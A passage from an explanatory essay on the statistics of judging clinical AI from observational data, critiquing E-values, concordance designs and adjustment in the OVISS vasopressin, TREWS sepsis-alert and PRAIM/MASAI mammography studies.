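Rhee reported an E-value of 18.37 for the gain of 0.0101 and took it as evidence that an E-value can be reassuring while the reward is confounded. An E-value is calculated from a risk ratio, but the gain is a difference in average reward, so Rhee converted it with exp(effect / standard error). With a standard error of about 0.0045, this gives exp(2.24) = 9.4, and hence an E-value of 18.37.

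But dividing an effect by its standard error measures the precision of the estimate. With enough data, a trivial gain would get an enormous E-value. In one of Rhee's alternative calculations, treating all 15 model fits as independent shrinks the standard error and raises the E-value to 302, although the gain is still 0.0101. Rhee acknowledges that the conversion is non-standard.

VanderWeele and Ding's paper on the E-value approximates the risk ratio as exp(0.91 × d), where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. If we treat the whole gain of 0.0101 as a change in disability, it is about 0.06 points on the disability scale, which has a standard deviation of 1.7 in these patients, so d is 0.036. The risk ratio is then 1.03 and the E-value about 1.2. A very weak hidden factor could have produced the result, and a correctly scaled E-value would have shown this.

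Several of Rhee's findings don't depend on the disputed explanation. Importance sampling could not evaluate the standard policy because the effective sample size was under 100, out of 44,894 patients. Developers sometimes skip fitted Q-evaluation and report the values that the AI learned in training, which tend to be too high because the AI picks whichever treatment has the highest estimate. In about 450 training runs, those values exaggerated the gain by a factor of 5 to 131. The largest three-month gain in the table was only 6% of the one-point difference that Rhee counts as clinically important. The result also changed sign under another reasonable reward, despite a p-value of 0.0002. That p-value came from 15 fits that reused the same patients, so it partly measured how repeatable the computation was.

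Rhee's check is also useful, but it should be interpreted differently. An evaluator can subtract from the reward a prediction based only on information from before treatment, keeping both policies and the rest of the reward fixed. The estimated gain should stay the same. If it changes by more than chance would explain, either the state omits a confounder or the model fits badly, and the original gain is not good evidence that the AI's advice would help.

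## Comparing cases by whether the advice was followed

When an AI makes many decisions per patient, off-policy evaluation loses most patients from its sample, because doctors rarely make the same choices as the AI throughout a stay. The concordance design keeps every case. An evaluator sorts cases, or single decisions, by whether the action taken matched what the AI recommended or would have recommended, then compares the two groups' outcomes. The design works on ordinary records, even if the doctors never saw the advice, and the result is an easily understood difference in deaths or breakdowns.

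Such results can persuade experts. After a concordance study of a drug for septic shock, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), a commentary from the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine, referred to "the potential superiority of algorithm-guided decision-making over conventional clinical judgment".

### Why cases that match the advice do better anyway

Advice is easier to follow in easy cases. In the invented table of 2,000 patients, doctors followed the AI's advice in 80% of mild cases and 20% of severe ones, so the advice appeared to save 15 lives per 100 patients even though it was worthless.

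The groups can differ even if doctors ignore severity, because the AI's recommendations depend on it. Suppose an AI recommends a useless drug for the sickest 87% of patients, and doctors who never see the recommendation give the drug to a random 31%. (The percentages come from the septic shock study.) Of every 100 patients, care matches the advice for about 27 of the sicker ones, who get the drug, and 9 of the milder ones, who don't. Milder patients make up 25% of the matched group but only 6% of the other, so a smaller share of the matched group dies. Adjustment can remove this difference because the AI's advice depends only on recorded features.

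Another problem is that staff who follow the advice may also be more attentive in general. A nurse who acts quickly on an AI's advice may also be quick to notice bleeding or a blocked drip. If that helps her patients, the comparison counts the benefit as an effect of the advice. The same applies to a mechanic who follows the software's advice and also tightens a loose belt.

Finally, a patient must live long enough to be treated as advised, so early deaths are counted in the "not followed" group. Suppose an AI recommends a useless drug for 1,000 patients on admission, and 100 die on the first day, before they can receive it. On the second day a random half of the 900 survivors get the drug, and 10% of each half later die. The "followed" group has 45 deaths among 450 patients, or 10%. The "not followed" group has 100 + 45 = 145 deaths among 550 patients, or 26%.

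Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, and Yates, Parks and Dodd (2025), in *Quantifying Potential Immortal Time Bias in Observational Studies in Acute Severe Infection*, warn that studies of diseases that kill early are especially prone to it. The bias may explain only part of a result. *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* grouped patients by the drugs they got in the first three hours but counted deaths from the start of that period. When the researchers counted only from the end of the three hours, their main estimate moved from −10.87 to −8.80 percentage points.

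### OVISS, an AI rule for starting vasopressin

Septic shock is sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors usually treat the low pressure with norepinephrine first, and may add a second drug, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find out when to add it. Their study, known as OVISS, covered 14,453 patients at 232 US hospitals. They trained the AI on 3,608 patients in California and tested the resulting rule on 628 others from the same hospitals and 10,217 from elsewhere. The table compares the rule with what doctors did for those 10,217 patients. The last four rows give medians at the time vasopressin started or would have started.

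| | Doctors | AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Norepinephrine dose (µg per kg per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Lactate, which rises in severe shock (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Organ failure score (0 to 24) | 9 | 7 |

Kalimouttou and colleagues divided each stay into one-hour blocks and counted a block as concordant if the doctors did what the rule recommended. They estimated the odds of death with a regression that weighted patients by the inverse of their probability of treatment, to adjust for recorded features that changed from hour to hour. The odds ratio for concordance was 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Comparing patients hour by hour should avoid the simplest form of immortal time bias, since everyone compared has survived to that hour.

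A hospital cannot work out from the odds ratio how many lives it would save by adopting the rule, because few patients got the treatment exactly as the rule advised. Doctors gave vasopressin to 2,362 of the patients for whom the rule recommended it, but started it in the recommended hour for only 338 (14%).

Concordance was also associated with much lower odds of needing dialysis or similar kidney support (odds ratio 0.47, interval 0.46 to 0.49). That interval is implausibly narrow, possibly because the calculation counted several hours from the same patient as separate evidence. Only 1,923 of the 10,217 patients ever had such treatment, and even an ideal comparison with that many events would give an interval of about 0.43 to 0.51.

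### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

Kalimouttou and colleagues report an E-value of 1.46. The E-value formula needs a risk ratio, and an odds ratio exaggerates the risk ratio when the outcome is common. Between 28% and 43% of these patients died, so the usual approximation takes the square root of the odds ratio. The inverse of 0.81 is 1.235, and its square root is 1.111, so

E-value = 1.111 + √(1.111 × 0.111) = 1.46.

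The confidence limit nearest to no effect is 0.91. Its inverse is 1.099, the square root of that is 1.048, and the E-value is 1.048 + √(1.048 × 0.048) = 1.27.

These values are low. Suppose some unrecorded problem, such as late antibiotics, doubles the risk of death. It would explain the whole result if it affected a third of the cases where care departed from the rule and a fifth of those where care matched it, since (1 + 1/3) / (1 + 1/5) = 1.111. Rates of 26% and 20% would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant. Either imbalance would have to remain after adjustment for everything on record.

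Kalimouttou and colleagues write that the hidden factor would have to raise both adherence to the rule and mortality by more than 45%. That direction is wrong, because a factor that raised both would make the rule look worse than it is. To create a false benefit, the factor must make death more likely and adherence less likely, as severe illness can.

Many unrecorded factors could be confounders. *ABC'S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) notes that the study lacked data on antibiotics, bacterial culture results, the use of other vasopressors, and whether doctors had dealt with the source of the infection. Even recorded measures of severity can have associations with death much stronger than the E-value. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* (Rimawi, 2025) describes a study by Sacha and colleagues of 1,409 patients from two of the databases that OVISS used. Compared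 with patients who started vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 9 µg per minute, those who started at 28 had nearly twice the odds of death, and those who started at 72 had nearly four times the odds. OVISS adjusted for the norepinephrine dose, but a doctor's unrecorded impression of the patient could easily add a risk ratio of 1.46.

### What the other checks could detect

One of the two negative controls in OVISS tested whether concordance predicted death in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered block of time. The odds ratio was 1.17 (0.94 to 1.44), not statistically significant. *A causal inference framework to compare the effectiveness of life‐sustaining ICU therapies* used a similar control because treatment should not affect whether a patient dies or leaves hospital in an odd or even hour. But the severity of the illness should not affect this either, so a badly confounded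 analysis would pass. The control might catch an error in how the programmers handled time.

In the other control, the researchers replaced the AI's rule with one that starts vasopressin two hours after shock begins, whatever the patient's condition. Matching this rule gave an odds ratio of 1.10 (0.94 to 1.30). Kalimouttou and colleagues find the lack of a significant association reassuring, but this rule is a poor negative control because it calls for vasopressin even earlier than the AI's rule does. If early vasopressin generally saved lives, matching this rule should have helped. So the result is some evidence against early vasopressin as the explanation, unless the benefit depends on choosing the right hour for each patient.

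Other checks changed the analysis itself:

| Change | Odds ratio for death when care matched the rule |
|---|---|
| None | 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91) |
| Adding hospital and intensive care unit features, one hospital system | 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01) |
| Discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11) |
| Two-hour blocks instead of one-hour blocks | Not significant |
| Same weight for every part of the reward | Not significant |

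An estimate can lose significance just because its interval widens, so the loss of significance does not prove that the effect is zero. But if matching the rule saved lives, some benefit should remain when the blocks are lengthened from one hour to two, and there is no medical reason to treat one hour as the correct length.

Changing the discount factor or the reward produces a different rule, so those rows show that the apparent benefit depends on how the programmers set up the training. With a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, a reward 24 hours away keeps 79% of its value, compared with 29% at 0.95. The reward was +1 for each hour of survival, −20 for death, and further points for improvements in blood pressure and other measurements. *OVISS*, an appraisal on the critical care website The Bottom Line, points out that without those further points, a patient who moved to an ordinary ward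 after 24 hours scored the same as one who died after 44 hours. Murray and colleagues add that many small rewards for better measurements can outweigh the penalty for death.

Adding hospital and unit features partly tests for attentive staff. The odds ratio of 0.87 comes from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center's hospitals, which supplied most of the test patients. Hospital and unit features can't capture differences between two doctors on the same unit or between a quiet night and a busy one. Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest that early vasopressin may reflect "increased clinical vigilance and aggressive monitoring".

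The study also compared the AI with three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L. Patients whose care matched the simple rules had significantly higher odds of death. Waiting for severe shock may be harmful, but confounding by indication would produce the same pattern, because the patients who get vasopressin under these rules are the ones doctors worry about most. Murray and colleagues object that the thresholds were too high for a fair test, and suggest starting vasopressin when lactate exceeds 2 mmol/L or six hours after shock begins.

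In the AI's favour, the association was similar among only those patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and who got it, so it isn't due only to differences between patients who got the drug and patients who didn't. But doctors still decided when each of these patients started the drug.

### Other evidence on early vasopressin

The two largest randomised trials of vasopressin in septic shock, VASST and VANISH, found no survival benefit, as ESICM acknowledges. Murray and colleagues cite pooled trials of vasopressin and similar drugs that gave a risk ratio for death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04). The OVISS odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 0.90 (its square root), which is within that range. The trials are therefore compatible with the OVISS result but don't support it, and they didn't test the AI's timing.

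Randomised and non-randomised studies of early vasopressin have produced different results. *Early vasopressin administration in septic shock* summarises a review of 15 studies. In the ten observational studies, patients who got vasopressin early were less likely to die. The five randomised trials found no significant reduction in deaths, although fewer patients needed kidney support. Confounding would explain the difference in deaths, but the trials may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

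More careful observational designs have not given a consistent answer. In *Effect of early adjunctive vasopressin initiation for septic shock patients*, White, Costa-Pinto and colleagues (2025) used data from 3,105 patients to emulate a trial. They estimated that 18.45% of patients would die in intensive care within 30 days if doctors started vasopressin within six hours, and 19.34% without it.

A study of 5,157 patients from two of the OVISS databases found a much larger difference. Its supplement, *Online Resource 1. STROBE and TARGET Checklist*, describes how the researchers dealt with immortal time. They made two copies of each patient's record, one assigned to starting vasopressin within three hours and the other to starting between three and six hours. They dropped a copy once the treatment departed from its assignment, so a patient who died in the first hour counted as a death under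 both strategies. The earlier start lowered deaths by an estimated 5.5 percentage points (4.4 to 6.9). Overall, 40.7% of the patients died, so even at the most favourable end of the range from the pooled trials, a 13% relative reduction, receiving the drug at all would lower deaths by about 5.3 points. It is hard to believe that starting it a few hours sooner does more than that. The method removes immortal time bias but still assumes that the records include every confounder.

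Sacha and colleagues found no significant link between the delay in starting vasopressin and death, after adjusting for the norepinephrine dose and lactate when vasopressin was started. This is weak evidence against early treatment, because if waiting lets the shock get worse, the higher norepinephrine dose is part of the harm from waiting, and adjusting for it hides that harm.

Several randomised trials address the timing of vasopressin directly. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* sets out a trial in which whole hospitals switch between starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.1 and of 0.4 µg per kg per minute, with deaths within 28 days as the main outcome. *Comparing early vasopressin to norepinephrine for treating septic shock* describes a planned Brazilian trial that would enrol 2,800 patients to compare early vasopressin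 with vasopressin as a later rescue treatment. Veeva's *early versus late adjunctive vasopressin in septic shock* lists a 300-patient trial of alerts that prompt doctors to start the drug at lower or higher norepinephrine doses. None of these trials tests the AI's rule, but if early vasopressin does well in them, hospitals might need only a fixed threshold.

### The TREWS sepsis alert

Doctors in OVISS never saw the AI's advice. An earlier, influential concordance study examined an AI that hospitals were using, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) from Johns Hopkins University. TREWS alerts staff when a patient may have sepsis. A clinician who agrees can confirm the alert, and the software then guides staff through the standard treatment steps.

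In 2022 the developers of TREWS published results for 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals, all of whom the system had flagged before they got antibiotics. Clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours for 4,220 of them. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a later review, reports that after adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in this group (1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%.

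Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls*, objected that the TREWS study compared quick responses with slow ones, so TREWS was running for both groups. They argued that a quick response might mean only that the doctor had already suspected sepsis. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and gives antibiotics sooner, with or without an alert, and is ready to confirm an alert when it comes. TREWS also waited for verifiable symptoms, which made it more likely that the doctor was already investigating.

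To show how large this effect could be, they invented an alert that contained no information. For each emergency patient at two other hospital systems, a computer flipped a coin repeatedly from the time of arrival and fired an alert at the first head. If the patient already had a lactate result above 1 mmol/L, the computer put the patient in the "study" group with 60% probability. Everyone else became a control, including patients without a lactate result. As in the TREWS study, the analysis covered only patients with sepsis who got their first antibiotic after the alert and within 24 hours.

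| | UC San Diego, study | UC San Diego, control | Grady Hospital, study | Grady Hospital, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 658 | 2,745 | 1,614 | 5,942 |
| Median hours to antibiotics | 2.2 | 4.6 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Died in hospital | 3.3% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

Controls had 2.21 times the odds of death at UC San Diego and 1.6 times at Grady after Nemati and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, other illnesses, the lactate level and two severity scores. No patient or doctor had seen an alert. The difference disappeared when the researchers also adjusted for whether the patient had a lactate result at all. Having the test showed that a doctor was already concerned, whatever the result.

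Adams, Henry and Saria (2022) replied for the TREWS team in *Addressing the 'coin flip model' and the role of 'process of care'*. They said that the coin-flip exercise proves bias in their study only if real clinicians respond to alerts as the computer did, and that Nemati and colleagues had offered no evidence that clinicians do. They also doubted that clinicians would use a random alert at all.

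That second point misses the purpose of the exercise, which was to show that the comparison can produce an apparent benefit even when the alert does nothing. But they were right that the computer separated the groups far more sharply than clinicians did. Everyone in the computer's study group had a lactate result above 1 mmol/L, compared with about one in six controls (estimated from the 60% rule and the group sizes). In the TREWS data, 73.6% of the promptly confirmed group had a lactate order before the alert, compared with 64.6% of the others.

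The gap was wider for blood cultures, which doctors order when they suspect a serious infection. Before the alert, 70.1% of the promptly confirmed group had a culture order, compared with 51.4% of the rest. Adams and colleagues then added earlier orders for lactate tests, cultures and fluids, the time since each order, the time of day, and how busy the unit was to their analysis. The reduction in mortality shrank from 3.3 points to 2.73 (confidence interval 1.06 to 4.52). They concluded that the new variables did not substantively change their findings, and noted that the old and new confidence intervals largely overlapped. The overlap is poor evidence, because both analyses used the same patients and would share most of any remaining bias.

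Both sides had financial interests. Nemati and Shashikumar co-founded and advise Healcisio, a UC San Diego start-up. Saria founded and holds shares in Bayesian Health, whose licence agreement with Johns Hopkins entitles Saria, Henry and the university to a share of revenue. Saria is also one of the OVISS researchers.

### What the exchange settled

Nemati and colleagues were right about the direction of the bias. Clinicians who confirmed alerts promptly were more likely to have already begun investigating or treating the patient, and adjusting for this removed about a sixth of the apparent benefit. But Nemati and colleagues did not show that the original result was severely biased, because the groups they simulated differed much more than the real ones.

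The exchange did not settle how much bias remains. Adams and colleagues accept that nobody can measure a clinician's suspicion directly, and a clinician's orders are an imperfect record of it. A doctor may order cultures as a routine precaution for one patient and out of alarm for another. Adjusting for a badly measured factor usually removes only part of its effect, so the true reduction is probably smaller than 2.73 points.

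A rough calculation shows how strong the remainder would have to be to explain the result. The adjusted relative reduction in deaths was 15.2% (a risk ratio of 0.848), which gives an E-value of 1.64. At the end of the interval closest to no effect, a reduction of 6.3%, the E-value is 1.33. Before the alert, 48.6% of the patients without prompt confirmation had no culture order, compared with 29.9% of the others. If a lack of suspicion not recorded in the orders was just as uneven, it would have to multiply the risk of death by about 2.3 to explain the whole reduction, but only by 1.4 to make the result statistically insignificant. Given the odds ratios of 1.6 and 2.21 from the coin-flip exercise, the lower figure seems quite possible. The higher one is less likely because the analysis had already adjusted for the orders.

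Even if no bias remained, the result would show only that a prompt response to the alert helps, not that having TREWS helps, because the comparison included no patients treated without it. Among later papers, *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* warns that the clinicians' responses were not randomised, but *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the study a "prospective multisite trial" that showed reduced mortality from sepsis. The study was prospective, but clinicians chose which alerts to confirm and how quickly.

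## Comparing cases handled with and without the AI

The TREWS study could not show whether having the alert helped, because the software was running for every patient. Testing that requires cases that people handled without the AI, and a way to tell how those cases differed from the rest. PRAIM, a study of breast cancer screening in Germany, had both. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared 260,739 women whose mammograms (breast X-rays) radiologists read with an AI's help to 201,079 women whose mammograms they read without it.

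In the German programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds something suspicious, a group of radiologists decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The AI, from the Berlin company Vara, was part of a program for viewing the images. It tagged more than half of the examinations as normal in the radiologist's worklist. It also provided a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these examinations unsuspicious, the program displayed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again.

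The 119 radiologists chose between Vara's program and their usual software for each examination they read. An examination was in the AI group if at least one of its readers submitted the report through Vara's program. In 59% of that group only one reader did, so the study mainly measures the effect of giving the AI to one of the two readers.

During the study, the researchers learned from users that some radiologists were reading the examinations tagged normal in Vara's program and then switching to their usual software for the rest. They did so because Vara's program lacked a zoom that enlarges all four images at once for part of the study, and because group discussions were easier when everyone had used the same software. This left the control group with more of the suspicious examinations, so the researchers had to abandon their original analysis plan.

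### Scoring the images that radiologists read without the AI

The researchers could measure this difference because the AI had scored every examination, including those where no radiologist saw the result. It tagged 59.4% of the AI group as normal and 53.3% of the control group. Of the 2,881 cancers that radiologists found, 2,836 were in examinations without the tag. The raw comparison was therefore unfair to the AI, because if radiologists had read equally well with and without it, they would have found about 15% more cancers per woman in the control group.

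In the Facebook experiments, adjustment failed because the records left out much of what determined who saw an advertisement. The PRAIM records contain the tag that prompted radiologists to switch programs. The dataset published with *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* includes the tag for both groups, so other researchers can repeat the analysis.

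A hidden score is useful for adjustment only if it means the same thing in both groups. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google ran its mammography AI at 12 sites of Britain's National Health Service without letting it affect care, the scores had shifted enough that the threshold needed resetting. PRAIM covered five makes of X-ray machine, and Vara updated its AI models three times during the study. A "normal" tag may therefore have meant slightly different things in different places and at different times, which is the problem behind the constant risk fallacy.

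Researchers can also use the hidden scores to test a more radical policy, in which nobody reads the examinations tagged normal. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers in those examinations and recalled 1,905 women. Skipping them would have missed about 1% of the group's detected cancers and avoided 16% of its recalls. This estimate requires few assumptions, because a cancer in an unread image can't be detected at that screening. The records can't show what would have happened if doctors had recalled every woman the AI flagged as suspicious. The European Society of Radiology's *AI for reading screening mammograms* points out that, in studies of old images, nobody knows what biopsies would have found in women whom only the AI flagged.

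### The causal diagram

Eisemann and colleagues decided what to adjust for by using a causal diagram, in which arrows show which factors affect which others. In this study, whether a woman has cancer affects how the AI tags her images, and the tag affects which program the radiologist uses. Whether she has cancer also affects whether the radiologist finds it. AI use and cancer detection would therefore be associated even if the AI had no effect on detection.

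Nobody can adjust for the presence of cancer, since some cancers go undetected. Adjusting for the tag is enough if cancer influences the choice of program only through the tag, because the choice is then unrelated to cancer among examinations with the same tag. According to the diagram, the analysis also had to adjust for the "reader set", the two or three radiologists who read the examination. There were 547 reader sets. This adjustment was needed because some radiologists like using AI more than others, and some find more cancers or recall more women.

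This reasoning fails if radiologists also chose the program by looking at the images. A radiologist might have opened an examination in Vara's program, noticed something worrying, and switched to the other software for its better zoom. The study groups examinations by the program in which the radiologist submitted the report, so the worrying examination would go to the control group and make the AI look worse than it is.

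The diagram implies 12 statements that two factors are unrelated once certain others are held fixed, and the data were consistent with all of them. This gives the diagram some support, but such tests can't detect a factor that nobody recorded. The diagram was also added late. It first appears in the revision history of *Code & supporting documents for "Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection"* (Eisemann and Baltus, 2025) in October 2024, in the third revision for the journal and seven months after the first release of the code.

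### Overlap weighting

Some reader sets used the AI for most examinations and others hardly ever did. The researchers used overlap weighting because weighting each examination by the inverse of its probability, as in the formula given earlier, could have let a few unusual examinations dominate the result. The propensity score, e, is the estimated probability that an examination was in the AI group, given its tag and reader set. An examination read with the AI gets a weight of 1 − e, and one read without it gets a weight of e.

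The table shows the effect for three hypothetical pairs of radiologists, each reading 1,000 examinations with the same tag.

| Share read with the AI | Total weight, with AI | Total weight, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 × 0.5 = 250 | 500 × 0.5 = 250 |
| 90% | 900 × 0.1 = 90 | 100 × 0.9 = 90 |
| 99% | 990 × 0.01 = 9.9 | 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 |

The two totals are equal for every pair, so each pair serves as its own control, and the pairs that divided their work most evenly count most.

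The drawback is that the result applies only to examinations that could realistically have been read either with or without the AI. Radiologists who always or never used the AI contribute almost nothing to the result, yet the managers of a screening programme that made the AI compulsory would need to know how those radiologists would perform.

Overlap weighting also depends on a good estimate of the propensity score e. Only some radiologists sorted their work by tag, so a regression that assumed they all had the same habit would leave some imbalance. To check this, Eisemann and colleagues compared examinations directly within each combination of tag and reader set, and they report results in line with their main ones.

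### What adjustment changed

The first and last rows for each outcome below are the published results. The middle rows come from adjusting the published counts for the tag alone, using the same two-step calculation as for the 2,000 patients.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers detected, adjusted for tag | 6.9 | 5.6 | +23% |
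| Cancers detected, adjusted for tag and reader set | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (5.7% to 30.8%) |
| Recalls, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls, adjusted for tag | 46.6 | 36.4 | +28% |
| Recalls, adjusted for tag and reader set | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (−6.5% to +1.7%) |

The tag confounded the comparison of detection rates as the researchers expected, and adjusting for it more than doubled the apparent gain. Recalls appeared higher with the AI in the raw figures and slightly lower after full adjustment, but adjusting for the tag alone made the excess larger. The reversal must therefore come mainly from the reader sets rather than the tag, because radiologists who recall a lot of women also used the AI a lot. Overlap weighting also changes which examinations count, but other weighting methods gave similar results. If the researchers had recorded the AI's scores but not who read the images, they would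 have attributed a 28% rise in recalls to the AI.

Further adjustment for age, breast density, earlier screening and supervision by a third radiologist left the 17.6% unchanged. Adjusting for individual radiologists instead of reader sets gave 19.0%.

The safety net's trigger rates are less reassuring. Among examinations without a normal tag, 3.7% in the AI group were suspicious enough to trigger it, compared with 3.3% in the control group, where the program recorded triggers without displaying them. So even among examinations with the same tag, the most suspicious images were about 12% more common in the AI group, which would inflate the AI's apparent benefit. Comparing the two groups within each reader set may remove this imbalance, and anyone could test that with the public data.

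Other evidence for the gain doesn't depend on the control group. In the AI group, radiologists changed their minds after a safety-net alert in 1,077 examinations, and 204 of those women had cancer. That is 0.8 per 1,000 women screened, close to the estimated gain of 1.0. The other radiologist would have caught some of these cancers without the alert, because one suspicious reading is enough to trigger a group discussion, so Eisemann and colleagues go too far when they write that the cancers would otherwise have been missed. Even so, the number makes a gain of several per cent easy to believe.

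The normal tags may have led radiologists to miss some cancers. At the control group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers in examinations tagged normal, but they found 20. The numbers are small enough that this could be chance, and the shortfall is minor compared with the overall gain.

Vara paid for the study and helped design it, interpret the data and write the paper. Eisemann and colleagues also disclose that three of the researchers are Vara employees with stock options. This is less of a concern because the data and code are published.

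### What the placebo test can rule out

A placebo test is a negative control in which the analyst replaces the real intervention with one that can't have had an effect. With such a test, Eisemann and colleagues found a 0.8% difference in detection, with an interval from −9.9% to 11.6%, and concluded that there was no residual confounding.

The interval is too wide for that conclusion. The test can't exclude a bias of 11.6%, which would account for about two-thirds of the 17.6% gain. If the interval instead describes the scatter of many repeated runs, the average of 0.8% is more precise than the interval suggests, but the test still covers only the confounding built into it. The test kept the main model's assumptions, including the radiologists' habit of sorting by tag, so it can show that the method works despite that habit. A factor missing from the model, such as a radiologist's reaction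 to the image, could bias the real comparison without affecting the placebo.

### When finding more cancers is not a benefit

Screening is meant to prevent deaths and harsh treatment, and detection is only a stand-in for those outcomes. A tumour found early might otherwise have grown and become harder to treat. But it might also have been found at the next screening with no harm from the delay, or never have caused illness. In the last case, which doctors call overdiagnosis, the woman has treatment she didn't need.

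The concern is greatest for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells remain inside the milk ducts, because only some cases ever become invasive. In PRAIM, adjusted detection of DCIS rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, an increase of 67.6% (interval 29.6% to 116.8%). Detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, an increase of 7.8% (interval −4.3% to 21.3%). So more than half of the additional cancers were non-invasive, and the study doesn't establish that the AI found more invasive ones.

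Detection of grade 1 invasive tumours, whose cells look most like normal ones, rose by 30%, while detection of grade 3 tumours, the most aggressive kind, fell by 29% (interval −48% to −1%). An AI that prompts radiologists to look again should not make them find fewer aggressive tumours. The fall may be due to chance, since the researchers examined many subgroups, but radiologists may also have missed some of these tumours, or the two groups of women may still have differed.

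Researchers can count interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, to learn whether early detection helped. If the AI finds dangerous tumours earlier, fewer should appear in this period. The PRAIM analysis required only 200 days of follow-up, and Eisemann and colleagues say answers will take two to three years.

### MASAI, a randomised comparison in Sweden

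A Swedish trial called MASAI compared breast cancer screening with and without AI. After each woman's mammogram, a computer randomly assigned it to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Random assignment made the groups alike apart from chance, so the trial didn't need to score the control group's images. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection for the 105,934 women who took part. The AI, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 9 or below, and two read the rest. The AI also marked suspicious areas, and radiologists had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously false.

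| | PRAIM | MASAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose whether to use the AI | Radiologists | Random assignment |
| Readers in the AI group | Two | One for about nine in ten women |
| Women's ages | 50 to 69 | 40 to 80 |
| Recalls without AI, per 1,000 | 38 | 19 |
| Change in cancers detected | +17.6% (5.7% to 30.8%) | +29% (9% to 51%) |
| Change in invasive cancers | +7.8% (−4.3% to 21.3%) | +24% (4% to 48%) |
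| Change in non-invasive cancers | +67.6% (29.6% to 116.8%) | +51% (3% to 119%) |
| Change in recalls | −2.5% (−6.5% to 1.7%) | +8% (−1% to 17%) |

The additional cancers detected in MASAI look more worth finding than those in PRAIM. Of the 76 in MASAI, 53 were invasive. Among the 21 additional cases of DCIS, 12 were of the highest grade and none were of the lowest.

The results for interval cancers were less decisive. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) found 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers set out to show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse, and they did. This is useful because the AI also cut the number of readings by 44%. But the trial did not show that interval cancers fell, though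 NDTV's *AI-Supported Mammography More Effective Than Standard Screenings For Breast Cancer* reported a 12% reduction as an established effect. A trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of that size. A screening trial that began in England in November 2026 is due to include nearly 700,000, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

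A large increase in detection can come with a much smaller benefit. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, but over the next two years the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93). The totals were therefore 420 and 355, whereas they would have been about equal if the AI had only led to earlier detection of cancers that would have surfaced within two years. The 65 extra cancers may be slow-growing tumours that a later screening would have found, or they may be overdiagnosis. Results from the next round of screening would help to distinguish between these explanations.

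Overdiagnosis can also distort sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening finds. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the AI (338 of 420) and 73.8% without it (262 of 355). If the AI had only added 65 harmless tumours to the control group's results, sensitivity would still have risen to 77.9% (327 of 420). More than half of the improvement could therefore have occurred without any woman benefiting. There is some evidence against this pessimistic reading, because the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer larger than two centimetres (38 against 48), though these numbers are small.

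Even interval cancers are a substitute for measuring deaths from breast cancer. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said in The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* that researchers use them because deaths take so long to evaluate.

### How far MASAI supports PRAIM

MASAI, a randomised trial, found that a similar kind of help had a similar effect, which makes it more plausible that PRAIM's gain in detection is real. But MASAI can't confirm PRAIM's adjustment the way a drug trial can test an emulation built to match it. The AI systems, countries, ages and ways of working all differed, so the true effects may differ too. MASAI's confidence interval is also wide enough that the 23% from adjusting for the tag alone fits it as well as the published 17.6% does.

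The trial is even less useful for checking the adjusted figure on recalls, where adjustment mattered most. PRAIM's raw increase of 16% lies just inside MASAI's interval, and its adjusted decrease of 2.5% lies just outside, but given the uncertainty in both studies, either figure is compatible with MASAI's result. The studies are also harder to compare because Swedish radiologists recall about half as many women as German radiologists do, even without AI.

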